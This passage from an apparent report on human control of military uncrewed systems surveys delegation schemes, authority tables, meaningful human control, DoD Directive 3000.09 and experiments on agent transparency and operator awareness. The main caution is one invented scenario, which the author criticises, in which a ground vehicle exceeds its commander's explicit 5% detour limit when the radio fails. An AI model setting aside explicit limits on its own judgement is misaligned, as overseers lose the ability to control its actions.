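British defence researchers had developed a similar scheme for fighter cockpits, called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). It has six levels. At "commanded", the pilot does the task alone. At "at call", the computer gives advice if the pilot asks, and at "advisory" it offers advice unprompted. At "in support", it acts once the pilot authorises it, and at "direct support" it acts unless the pilot revokes its authority. At "automatic", it acts by itself and the pilot can only interrupt.

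Pilots using PACT agree on a set of these contracts with the computer before take-off. A pilot might leave jamming an enemy radar to the computer but keep the choice of weapon, and would not have to reconsider either decision under fire. A successor called COMPACT also assigns authority by task and reached a trial with military personnel.

A working agreement is an editable record of which tasks the operator and the machine each perform, and under what conditions. At the air base, the agreement might have three rules. When an unknown boat approaches, the software picks a drone and the operator approves it. When a drone's battery falls below 20%, the software recalls it and reports. Only the operator may order a warning broadcast. If the battery rule keeps leaving the pier without cover, the operator can change it without touching the others, and the officer on the next shift can see what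 changed.

IMPACT, the base-defence software described earlier, includes working agreements to divide the work around its plays. Behymer and colleagues ran an initial evaluation of the system with seven participants, according to *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021). Seven participants are enough to find faults in a design but too few to measure a modest benefit. The evaluation also tested the station as a whole, so it cannot isolate the effect of the agreements. Other researchers have used IMPACT to study how much planning software should explain.

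### Eight German pilots

Heilemann and colleagues tested another way of setting limits at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. In their simulator, a fighter pilot commanded three uncrewed combat aircraft through planning software. The pilot selected a target and a task, adjusted details such as tactics, and then decided how much of the scheduling to leave to the software:

- With team delegation, the software chose both the aircraft and the task's place in the schedule.
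- With vehicle delegation, the pilot chose the aircraft and the software chose when it would do the task.
- With position delegation, the pilot also chose where the task came in that aircraft's list.
- With time delegation, the pilot fixed an exact start time that the software had to respect.

If a new task delayed an existing one, the software postponed every task that depended on the delayed one. For example, if one aircraft had to photograph a bridge before another could bomb it, and the first was going to be three minutes late, the software would postpone the bombing too.

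Eight experienced German Air Force aircrew, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado, flew two missions with this software and two in which they scheduled every task by hand. Air-defence missiles appeared without warning, so the aircrew had to change their plans in flight.

The software saved an average of 0.9 seconds per task, a small but statistically significant difference. Heilemann and colleagues excluded all delegations that took more than 20 seconds, most of which were planned manually, so this figure probably understates the benefit. The excluded delegations mainly involved tasks that depended on one another, where the software's advantage was much clearer. However, the statistical test treated more than 400 delegations from only eight people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

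Participants made three errors when planning by hand and two when using the software. They took about 180 seconds to find and correct an error by hand but about 20 seconds with the software, which pointed out conflicts. These times are only a rough indication because they are based on five errors in total.

The pilots could also order a "team task", such as finding and destroying a missile site, and let the software divide it among the aircraft. They used this option in 81% of the situations that called for teamwork, and it saved them an average of 9.5 seconds. The software split these orders into 105 smaller tasks. The pilots later moved nine of these tasks to another aircraft, all from their own fighter.

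Those nine changes came about because some pilots did not want the software to assign them work, a condition nobody had given it. The pilots noticed because the unwanted tasks appeared on their schedules. They might not have noticed a poor choice between two uncrewed aircraft as easily.

For single tasks, participants strongly preferred position delegation to the less restrictive options, although one participant relied mainly on vehicle delegation. Heilemann and colleagues inferred from this that the pilots were not overloaded. If so, the experiment provides little evidence of how tightly overloaded pilots would restrict the software. They also warned that delegating might take too long in time-critical situations.

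Each pilot then completed six full missions of increasing difficulty. The pilots reported high trust and spent little time monitoring the uncrewed aircraft. But the researchers had not built failures into either the planner or the aircraft, so neglecting to monitor them had no consequences. The experiment supports this method of giving orders when the machines work properly, but it did not test whether pilots would notice a failure in time.

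### A table of authority for Drone 4

An operator could combine several of these instructions in a short table. In the invented example below, the operator authorises Drone 4 to leave its patrol route and follow a boat between 22:00 and 06:00. The drone must stay at least 100 metres from the boat and report to the operator.

| Condition | Setting |
|---|---|
| Permitted area | Over water, within 3 km of the fuel pier |
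| Target type | Small motorboats |
| Confidence threshold | At least 80% that the object is a small motorboat |
| Time limit | 10 minutes per boat, then back to the patrol route unless the operator extends the limit |
| Action if communications fail | Finish following the current boat within these limits, then fly home |

The confidence threshold is reliable only if developers have calibrated the drone's image-recognition software for conditions like those in which the drone is flying. The software gives each object a score, and with proper calibration, a score of 80% means that one identification in five is wrong. If the developers calibrated it with pictures taken in clear weather, the software might misidentify half the objects that receive the same score in fog.

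Suppose that at 02:10 the camera picks up an object 2.4 kilometres from the pier and the software gives it a 91% chance of being a small motorboat. The drone follows it and sends a report. At 02:16 someone jams the radio link. The drone keeps following the object for the remaining four minutes and turns for home at 02:20.

The operator has heard nothing since 02:16 but knows roughly when the drone should return. If it is still missing at 02:35, something has probably gone wrong. The conditions therefore let the operator infer some of the drone's behaviour without any communication.

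The following night, Drone 4 follows another motorboat across the same stretch of water. The boat hits a rock and sinks, leaving three people in the sea. The recognition score falls to 30%, so the drone stops following and returns to its patrol route. This complies with every line of the table, but no camera is now pointed at the three people, who may drown.

An attentive operator can send the drone back to the scene if the link is working. If the link has failed, the drone flies home and the operator learns of the accident from the recording, perhaps too late. The operator can add an instruction about people in the water, but it won't cover the next surprise. A broader rule would cover more cases by having the drone stay and call the operator if the object disappears or seems to change into something else. This would cause some false alarms when a wave hid a boat, and the drone would still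 need a second instruction for when nobody answers.

### Control before and during the mission

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, distinguish prior control of a machine from real-time control. Both involve moral decisions, which they define broadly as decisions that affect human values such as safety or privacy. People exercise prior control by making a moral decision before the problem arises, and real-time control by making it as the problem arises, for example by taking over the steering.

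Prior control gives people more time to think but less information about the circumstances. Real-time control gives them current information if the machine communicates it properly, but they may have only seconds to use it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions as early as possible while keeping the ability to adjust them at the last minute.

For example, a surveillance drone may find civilians in its search area. Flying low improves the search but gives the civilians less privacy. A commander could ban low flight over civilians before the mission, or an operator could watch the pictures and take over when civilians appear. The commander could also combine the two by setting a ban that the operator can lift for a good reason.

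Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between machines that only carry out human decisions and machines that make their own. A guided torpedo hits a target that people chose before launch. People leave more to a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship, and more still to an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The wording of a condition can change how much is left to the machine. If the operator of Drone 4 changed "small motorboats" to "threatening boats", the drone would have to judge people's intentions instead of recognising a type of vessel.

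TNO invited eight soldiers to try an early design in virtual reality. They walked on a treadmill through a town after an explosion, in a team of soldiers and unarmed, dog-shaped robots searching for victims. Several considered human control important but did not want the added workload of approving many of the robot's actions. The researchers took this as a reason to invest in prior control.

The soldiers also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Some found it hard to tell whether a robot in front of them was friendly. In response, the researchers required the next design to help soldiers keep track of the robots' location and activities.

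These are comments from eight people about a simulated mission, so they can guide a design but cannot show that it works. They do reveal a problem with relying on prior control, which could spare soldiers many requests for approval but would not help them know what an unseen robot was doing. With fewer requests, soldiers would also get fewer reminders of the robot's activity.

At a workshop a week later, participants pointed out that missions seldom go as planned. The researchers concluded that commanders could prepare "what-if" instructions for likely departures from the plan. These would cover events such as a blocked street or a second explosion, but only if someone had anticipated them.

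### Meaningful human control and the American rules

Campaigners, diplomats and engineers often demand that people keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they have not agreed on a definition. Van Diggelen and colleagues require that people make all the moral decisions and have the time and information to do so. The machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four elements that commonly appear in other definitions:

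- Operators have enough training and information to make informed decisions.
- They can intervene effectively, and have enough time to do it.
- The system is predictable and reliable, and has gone through extensive testing.
- People remain accountable for it from its design to its retirement.

A table like Drone 4's could meet part of this standard because it makes the drone more predictable and records who authorised what. But it does not give an operator time to intervene, and it cannot provide a way to do so once the link has failed.

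The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

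The directive does require limits that resemble the lines of an authority table. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area, and under other constraints, that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get the operator's input before continuing. Operators also need an interface they can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

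Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The word "appropriate" usefully lets human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation, but it makes compliance hard for outsiders to judge. Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons now uses a similar term, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

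### Giving orders by intent

Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with command. They argue that continuous supervision slows a force down and depends on communications that an enemy will try to cut. Western armies already use an alternative with people, called mission command. Commanders explain the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risks they accept, and leave subordinates to work out how to achieve that result. Under "meaningful human command", machines would also receive orders of this kind.

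In their fictional example, an uncrewed ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that runs partly under trees. The vehicle should put concealment before speed and report at once if its risk of detection rises too far. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, it should notify the commander and recommend what to do.

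The vehicle repeats the mission, the route and the main limits back to the commander. US Army doctrine distinguishes two such checks between people. In a confirmation brief, straight after receiving an order, subordinates explain how they understand the commander's intent, their own tasks and their relation to other units, which can reveal that they misunderstood the order. In a back brief, after some planning, they explain how they intend to carry out the mission, which can reveal a bad plan even if everyone understood the order.

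Both checks could work with machines. In a confirmation brief, Drone 4's software might show the operator the permitted area on a map, which would expose a mistyped distance. In a back brief, it might show how it would respond to several simulated boats. Neither check would reveal the problem of the sinking boat unless the simulation included a sinking boat or the operator thought to ask about one.

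In the story, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2% to 3% to the journey, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle sends a message, which does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of it partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as a machine using disciplined initiative to serve its commander's intent. But the order was also badly written. The vehicle had warned that debris often blocked this route, yet the commander didn't say what to do if the track was blocked and the radio was dead. The order also didn't make clear whether the vehicle should wait for a reply after sending its recommendation. One more line, allowing a detour of up to 10% if communications failed, would have produced the same result without requiring the machine to decide which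 of its limits mattered least.

The vehicle guessed correctly in an invented scenario, and no experiment supports the proposal. The same reasoning could have led the vehicle to break a limit that the commander had set for a reason it did not know, such as a friendly minefield beside the detour. The proposal makes a reasonable case that machines will need some way to act when links fail, but not that a machine can safely infer when to set aside an explicit limit.

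A proposal from TNO would keep firmer limits on the most serious actions. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) first designed two interfaces for supervising a group of uncrewed naval boats. In one, the software suggested tasks and the operator chose among them. In the other, the operator set goals, and the software created tasks and started them without waiting. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that built up to an acute threat, and neither interface was a clear favourite.

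The researchers then combined them into a new design, in which the software gathers and interprets information largely by itself and ranks possible actions for the operator. It carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping boats clear of one another, and reports them afterwards. Dangerous or escalatory actions need human approval. Before a mission, people can lock a critical task to this setting so that nobody can make it autonomous once the mission has started. Two more experts evaluated this design, and they too preferred different levels of automation for different stages of a decision.

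A lock of this kind would stop an overloaded operator from handing the machine a decision that a commander wanted a person to make. But the design's definition of "human-approved" has a serious gap, because it lets the software act either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. The boat could therefore act while the operator is busy on the radio, which is in effect management by exception. For a locked task, the boat should do nothing if the countdown ends without approval.

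Van Tuijn and colleagues describe the interaction design as a concept and say that they have not fully evaluated its claimed benefits. So far, the opinions of four experts justify only building and testing the design.

### When conditions go stale

The main objection to prior control is that operators base conditions on how they imagine the situation beforehand. A condition that was right when the operator wrote it can become outdated. Operators can also omit a case, as Drone 4's table omitted people in the water.

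A simple calculation shows how quickly small changes can add up. Suppose each of the table's five settings has a 2% chance per hour of becoming wrong, because the weather changes, a fishing fleet leaves harbour or friendly boats move into the area. If these changes are independent, the chance that all five are still right after t hours is

0.98^(5t).

This gives 90% after one hour, 82% after two and 45% at the end of an eight-hour night. An operator who reviewed the table every two hours would start each period with fresh settings, so the chance would never fall below 82%. The 2% is invented, and a real figure could be far higher during an attack. The calculation still supports giving every authorisation an expiry time, and a shorter one when events are moving fast.

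Expiry times do not address cases that the operator's instructions leave out. Miller (2014) accepts that no operator can list every case, because complete instructions would amount to writing a computer program. Human subordinates fill the gaps with shared assumptions. For example, a football captain does not have to tell the team not to shoot their opponents, even though shooting them might help a play succeed.

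Miller calls these assumptions a "backplane" and notes that many machines already have a basic version. Some drones return to a set point when they lose their control signal, and warn the operator when fuel runs low. He suggests connecting such defaults to the plays, so that the software would flag a play that needs too much fuel before starting it. Defaults can also cover events that whoever wrote an order never considered. For Drone 4, a general rule to keep watching people in danger would have covered the sinking boat, as well as a swimmer or a burning ship.

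But designers have to foresee the need for each default, and defaults can conflict. For example, staying with the swimmers might drain the battery the drone needs to get home. Miller acknowledges that explicit orders and background assumptions will sometimes combine in unexpected ways.

Enemies can also learn the rules. If Drone 4 always leaves after ten minutes, a raiding party can send one boat to wait offshore until the drone leaves, and then send another. If the drone always flies home when it loses contact, an enemy can drive it away with a cheap jammer. Varying the time limit from patrol to patrol would make the first tactic harder, but it would also make the drone less predictable for its own operator.

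Real-time control is the best option when a link exists and the operator is paying attention. An operator who sees three people in the water does not need a rule about them. Prior control is most useful when the operator is busy or out of contact, but that is also when a correction is least likely to arrive. Orders by intent are supposed to cover such cases, but they leave the judgement to the machine. None of the experiments described here tested whether a machine would judge well in a case its operator had not foreseen. The RoboFlag players and the German pilots remained in contact throughout and could correct their machines at any time.

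Designers can at least choose what happens when the conditions do not cover a case. Drone 4's table is a list of permissions, so the drone does only what the table allows, and an omission makes it do too little, as when it abandoned the swimmers. If the table were a list of prohibitions, the drone could do anything not on the list, including things the designers would have forbidden had they thought of them. Unnecessary observation uses some battery charge and leaves a gap in the patrol, so a commander might reasonably accept a short list of prohibitions for it. A list of permissions is safer for weapons, because a shot cannot be called back, whereas the operator may still be able to respond in another way if a drone wrongly holds its fire.

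## Does telling operators what the machine decided keep them aware?

An operator who delegates a decision can still have the machine report it. In principle, this keeps the operator informed without taking the time needed to make or approve the decision. But reports take time to read, and people can read that something happened without working out what it means, much like the participants under full automation in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

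### Four kinds of message

Suppose Drone 4 is flying straight across the harbour to look at a boat near the fuel pier, and the planning software reroutes it along the north shore. The software could report the change in four ways, separately or together.

| Kind of message | Example | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| That the machine acted | Drone 4 has left the direct route and is following the north shore. | 1 |
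| Why it acted | A patrol boat reported radio jamming over the harbour. | 2 |
| What it expects next | Drone 4 will reach the pier at 02:14, three minutes late, with 35% battery. | 3 |
| How sure it is | The jamming report is 40 minutes old. There is a 60% chance that the jamming continues. | 3 |

With only the first message, the operator knows where the drone is going. The reason lets the operator compare the decision with other information. For example, if a patrol has just radioed that it has switched off the jammer, the detour is unnecessary. The prediction helps the operator judge whether three minutes matter. The estimate of certainty gives the operator grounds to check the jamming report even if nobody has radioed.

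The levels in the table come from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model in work at the US Army Research Laboratory. An agent here is software that observes its surroundings and acts towards a goal. Transparency is how well its interface helps an operator understand its intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account. Level 3 covers its predictions, including the chance of success and any uncertainty.

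The levels resemble Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. Endsley's levels build on one another, while Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information that a designer can combine as needed. An operator in a hurry might need only the new route and the arrival time, which are levels 1 and 3. Because the model puts predictions and uncertainty in the same level, an experiment that adds all of level 3 cannot show which of the two caused an effect.

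Chen and colleagues want operators to accept an agent's correct suggestions and override its wrong ones, so greater transparency should make operators trust an unreliable agent less. Surveys in which operators report more trust in a machine that explains its decisions are therefore weak evidence that the explanations help.

### Does more information raise awareness?

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested the model with 45 students. Each student watched a display that tracked a simulated ground robot travelling with an infantry squad, and answered questions at stops along the route. The researchers divided the students into three groups of 15:

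- The status group saw four icons for the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications, coloured green, yellow or red.
- The reasons group also saw zones on the map where shelling, jamming or rough ground could hinder the robot, or where friendly conditions could help it.
- The projection group also saw the predicted state of the robot's resources at the end of the route, and faded zones where the information was uncertain.

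Each student answered eight questions 18 times each. The table gives the average scores for six of them.

| Question | Status | Reasons | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green? | 92.4% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Which resources fell last? | 79.3% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| Which resource is of least concern? | 81.7% | 78.3% | 76.8% |
| When did the robot's status last change? | 59.5% | 62.7% | 64.3% |
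| What hazard did the robot last pass through? | 37.1% | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| Why did its resources fall? | 30.8% | 85.5% | 79.2% |

The large gaps in the last two rows are misleading because the status group's display did not show hazards, so the correct answer for that group was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered this unfair and left these questions out of the comparison between all three groups. On the other four questions in the table, the groups averaged 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%. The groups differed significantly in a combined test of these four questions, but not on any single question after correction for multiple comparisons. The reasons and projection groups did not differ significantly from each other, and workload did not differ significantly across the three groups.

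This is little support for the idea that each level of information adds to awareness. But none of the eight questions was directly about what would happen next, which was the main information added to the projection group's display. The students also had no decisions to make about the robot, so they had little reason to think about the explanations.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews research published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Of the 17 studies that met its criteria, nine measured awareness. Some found that awareness improved, some found no effect, and some found both in different experiments or with different measures.

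The kind of information seems to explain some of the difference. In one of three nuclear control-room experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, operators reported better awareness when the system announced what equipment had failed and why, but not when it announced only what had failed. In another study, a robot on a track already reported what it detected and how it was turning. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve people's awareness, perhaps because they could already guess why it was turning.

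Where the information appears may also matter. In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant and reported its activities on separate displays. The operators' awareness did not improve, and they became worse at detecting deviations in the plant. The new displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

The results may also depend on the operator's role. Van de Merwe and colleagues found somewhat consistent benefits when people supervised a machine and could step in, but no clear pattern when they only watched. The choice of measure also affected the result in a study of a helicopter crew working with drones, where awareness improved on SAGAT's questions but not on SART's self-ratings.

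These explanations come from comparing a few studies that differed in many ways. The comparison between announcing a failure and explaining it is the most direct, but it also relied on SART. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without relevant expertise.

### Do reasons help operators catch mistakes?

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested whether an agent's reasons help people overrule it when it is wrong. In each of two experiments, 60 people supervised a simulated convoy like the one in the earlier RoboLeader experiment. The agent proposed 18 route changes over three missions. Six were wrong, and messages from a commander gave participants enough information to spot them.

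One group of 20 received only the proposals. A second group also received the reasons, such as fog on the current route. A third also learned how many hours old the information was. The map showed hazards on only the current route in the first experiment and on both routes in the second. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer in the second experiment and included how much weight it gave each hazard.

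| Average number of errors | Proposal only | With reason | With reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: right proposals rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Second experiment: wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second experiment: right proposals rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

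In the first experiment, people who received reasons accepted about two thirds fewer wrong proposals than people who did not. Adding the age of the information removed most of this benefit, which is surprising because an operator should want to know whether a report is out of date. Wright and colleagues suggest that the ages made the reasons ambiguous and that participants responded by deferring to the agent. For example, someone who learns that a report is four hours old still has to judge whether that is too old.

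The group that received reasons without ages made the most correct choices but gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust rating. This fits Chen and colleagues' warning about using trust to judge transparency.

The three groups did not differ significantly in the second experiment. Participants could see the hazards on both routes, and even those given no reasons accepted only one wrong proposal in six, but they also rejected almost a third of the right ones. Across the groups, participants averaged about 13.3 correct choices out of 18, compared with 14.8 in the first experiment. The additional information may have made people more sceptical without making them better at telling right proposals from wrong ones, although comparing two sets of volunteers is less reliable than comparing groups within one experiment.

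Two experiments that used IMPACT, the base-defence software, found more consistent benefits. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, participants in one experiment accepted more right plans and rejected more wrong ones as the agent gave more information. The other experiment found a higher share of correct responses. Neither found an increase in workload, but participants in one took longer to respond. The experiments did not measure situational awareness, so participants may have become better at checking plans without learning more about the rest of the base.

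Experiments by an Australian group raise doubt about how well explanations protect against mistakes. Participants used advice that was sometimes wrong to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could detect the vehicle. In the most recent experiments, the basic display showed how much weight the software gave each factor. The detailed display also showed the software's scores for both vehicles and the conditions, such as rain, that it had taken into account.

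Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments. With the detailed display, people accepted more of the right advice, decided faster and reported less workload. However, they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the software overall. The detailed display contained evidence of the software's errors, such as a missing weather symbol or a wrong number, but participants made too little use of it.

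This pattern would be more dangerous with a less reliable machine. In the first of two experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues reported in 2025, people accepted 88% of right advice with the basic display and 92% with the detailed one. The advice was right 80% of the time, so the increase added 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 percentage points to the share of correct decisions. A 16-point fall in the share of wrong advice that people rejected would cancel this gain. If jamming made the advice right only half the time, the gain would be 2 points, and a 4-point fall would cancel it.

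These results may differ from RoboLeader's because RoboLeader's advice was easier to check. A participant who read that RoboLeader's advice was meant to avoid fog could compare this with a message from the commander that the fog had cleared. Finding an error in the vehicle scores required comparing several symbols and numbers. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that a reason is most useful when the operator can check it in one step.

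### The cost of reading everything

In the earlier example of an attack on the base, the operator kept eight decisions and delegated 32 in ten minutes, which left 260 seconds to follow the delegated ones. Reading a three-second message about each would take 96 seconds. Reading a ten-second full explanation of each would take 320 seconds, which is more than the operator has. Reading full explanations of eight and short messages about the other 24 would take 152 seconds, but someone or something would have to choose which eight to explain in full.

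Transparency gives operators more information, but only two of the studies in the 2022 review found that it increased workload, and some found a reduction. Any added workload is probably greatest when several machines report at once.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this question in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using software for search and rescue. They first showed recordings of simulated searches to 26 students on a course about drone software. When the recordings showed several drones changing their behaviour at the same time, with explanations, 83% of the students could not understand or check every event.

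The researchers redesigned the display to show a short notice next to each drone describing the event and the drone's response, for example that it had detected mist and was flying lower and slower. A larger box with pictures and further explanation appeared only when the software's confidence in its decision was low. They then recruited 78 online workers, who each watched one of five videos about 90 seconds long. Seven people with drone experience watched all five.

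In two of the videos, one drone correctly reported a person while another wrongly reported mist. Of the workers who saw short notices, 64% understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed explanations. This suggests that shorter messages can improve awareness, but only about 16 workers watched each video, so the difference is two or three people. The median workload was almost the same, at 86 out of 100 with short notices and 84.5 with detailed explanations.

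The participants' comments are consistent with overload. Their most common complaint was that things happened too fast. One experienced participant had time to read the details for only one drone, and another said the map drew their attention away from other information. The experienced participants also paid more attention to a possible missing person than to mist, and one found the weather alerts confusing.

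### Letting the operator choose

If too many messages overload operators, a designer could let them choose how many they get. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) tested this in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*. Each operator supervised a network of different types of uncrewed vehicles alone, and could change how often the software prompted them to review a plan it had generated.

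Most operators changed the prompt rate, but the rate they started with influenced the rates they chose later. Operators who started with more frequent prompts also performed significantly worse. They did manage their workload successfully by controlling how often they switched between tasks.

An earlier paper on the work, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere, Clare and Cummings, 2010), recommended letting operators adjust how often the software generates plans for approval. The results support this only with the caution that too high a starting rate may harm performance, even if operators are free to lower it. The published findings concern performance and workload, so they do not show whether operators who saw fewer plans knew less about the mission.

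Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose the amount of detail instead of the frequency. In their first experiment, 73 students chose between the basic and detailed displays before each mission. In the second, 88 students started each mission with the basic display and could ask for more detail at any time. The advice was right 80% of the time in both experiments.

Participants chose the detailed display for only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared immediately and didn't clutter the screen. In total, 33 of the 161 students never chose it. Participants tended to ask for detail on missions they considered difficult, but they did not ask for it significantly more often when the researchers threatened a larger cut to their bonus for a mistake.

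Letting people choose whether to see an explanation did not make them more accurate than a fixed display did in either experiment, nor did it lead them to reject more of the wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that people who asked for an explanation would read it more carefully, but the results did not support this. One problem is that operators have to suspect an error before they ask for the information that would reveal it, and they have no reason to suspect one when the decision looks easy.

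Letting operators choose when to see explanations can still save time. Tatasciore and colleagues describe another experiment in which some participants requested explanations as needed, while others had to go through every level in order. Those who could choose requested detailed information on 68% of trials. They decided faster than the others and were about as accurate. For an operator with a queue of proposals, the time saved would be worthwhile even without a gain in accuracy.

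The participants in the two Australian experiments were students with about an hour of training who worked on one decision at a time. Experienced operators might know better when they need an explanation, but they might also get used to approving familiar recommendations without one.

### Knowing the machine and knowing the battle

An operator can know what a drone is doing and still misunderstand the battle. Awareness of the machine covers its location, condition, plans and reasons. Awareness of the battle also covers the enemy, friendly forces, civilians and the terrain, including things no machine has reported.

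One of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's videos clearly shows that people can understand what a drone is doing and still misjudge the state of the mission. In it, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Of the workers who watched this video, 87.5% understood what the drone was doing. But on average they answered only 23% of questions about the state of the mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a video in which a single drone correctly recognised mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed that the drone following the object had found a person.

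Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse. Their experiment cannot show this, because every video included some explanation. Poor video quality may also have contributed, since workers who watched the mistaken drone often complained that they could not recognise objects. Still, an accurate report of a machine's conclusion can mislead an operator when that conclusion is wrong.

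The first RoboLeader experiment suggests another way that the two can differ. The researchers asked participants about their surroundings, the reasons for their route choices and the future of the convoy. Higher scores were better, and scores could be negative.

| Average score | Proposal only | With reason | With reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing surroundings | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Understanding the situation | 11.4 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
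| Predicting what would happen | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

The group that received both reasons and ages noticed significantly more about its surroundings than the group that received reasons alone. Predictions also tended to improve with more information, while understanding did not differ significantly. Yet the group that received both, which scored best on noticing and predicting, accepted more than twice as many wrong proposals as the group that received only reasons. Wright and colleagues suspect that watching their surroundings drew its members' attention away from the route decisions.

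An operator could therefore get a high total score on an awareness test and still have missed the one fact that should have stopped a decision. Boyce and colleagues' questions have a similar limitation. Most of them concerned the robot's resources and recent movements, so someone could answer them all correctly and know little about what the squad was facing.

A machine's reasons for its decisions can connect the two kinds of awareness, because they often contain information about the battle. An operator who learns only that Drone 4 has taken the shore route knows more about the drone. If the operator also learns that it chose this route because someone is jamming radios over the harbour, that could be the first sign of an attack. A location report might reassure soldiers like those in TNO's trial, who felt less in control when a robot was out of sight, but it would not give them this warning.

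### Can the operator still intervene?

A message about a decision the machine has already made can arrive too late to change it. The operator can stop or reverse the action only if

d + w + r + a < T,

where d is the delay before the message arrives, w is the wait before the operator looks at it, r is the time needed to read it and decide, and a is the time a new order takes to reach the machine and take effect. T is the time before the action becomes irreversible.

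Suppose the software sends Ground Robot 2 from the north fence to the fuel pier, two minutes away. The message telling the operator arrives after 2 seconds and goes unread for another 23, the average wait in the earlier example for an operator who is busy 70% of the time. The operator takes 12 seconds to read it and decide, about as long as participants spent on RoboLeader's longer explanations. The order to return takes 3 seconds. The robot therefore turns round after 40 seconds and needs about another 40 to get back, leaving the fence uncovered for about 80 seconds.

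That may be acceptable for a patrol robot, but a report cannot replace consent when an action is quick and irreversible. If the software had broadcast a ten-second warning to the boat, the broadcast would have ended before the operator read about it, and if it had fired a shot, the operator could not have undone it. The operator would also sometimes take much longer than 40 seconds to respond, because 23 seconds is an average.

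A late message can still improve the next decision. An operator who knows that Robot 2 has left will not count on it to guard the fence, and may send another vehicle or change the rule that let it leave. An accurate record also helps the officer on the next shift and anyone who later investigates a mistake. These are good reasons to report every important decision, but a report does not show that the operator was in control when the machine acted.

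Most of the experiments do not test this situation. In the RoboLeader and Australian experiments, the agent proposed an action and the participant chose whether to accept it. The RoboLeader simulation also paused while participants decided, so they could study the agent's reasons without the convoy moving on. The students who watched the ground robot and the people who watched drone videos could not intervene.

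The closest evidence comes from two studies in the 2022 review in which people monitored several drones and steered them away from hazards. Participants were more aware and reported less workload when the drones communicated their capabilities, for example by displaying changes to their flight paths. There was also some evidence that participants started evasive manoeuvres sooner. These findings support informing operators during an action, while they can still affect the result, but do not show that operators would respond in time to a report of a completed decision.

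Time pressure may also reduce the value of a good explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, people used automation less well when they had tight deadlines or additional tasks, and transparency did not offset this. Operators usually delegate because they are short of time or have other tasks to do.

### Alerts, timing and summaries

An alert can help an operator find the message that needs action. In one of the drone videos, a drone had a mechanical failure and needed manual control to avoid a crash. The display showed a blinking controller icon and a request for help. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken control. But they saw one urgent alert in a short video, while an operator on a long watch might see many, including false alarms. Alerts can also distract, as in the earlier experiment where people noticed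 fewer changes on a map when a robot's status bar flashed.

The same study used the software's confidence to decide which events needed a detailed explanation. This shortens the text, but it gives operators the least evidence when the software is confident and wrong. In the video with short notices, one drone reported mist that was not there, with enough confidence to suppress the longer explanation. Only two of the seven experienced participants noticed the error. The amount of detail could instead depend on how much harm a mistake could do, but the study did not compare the two rules.

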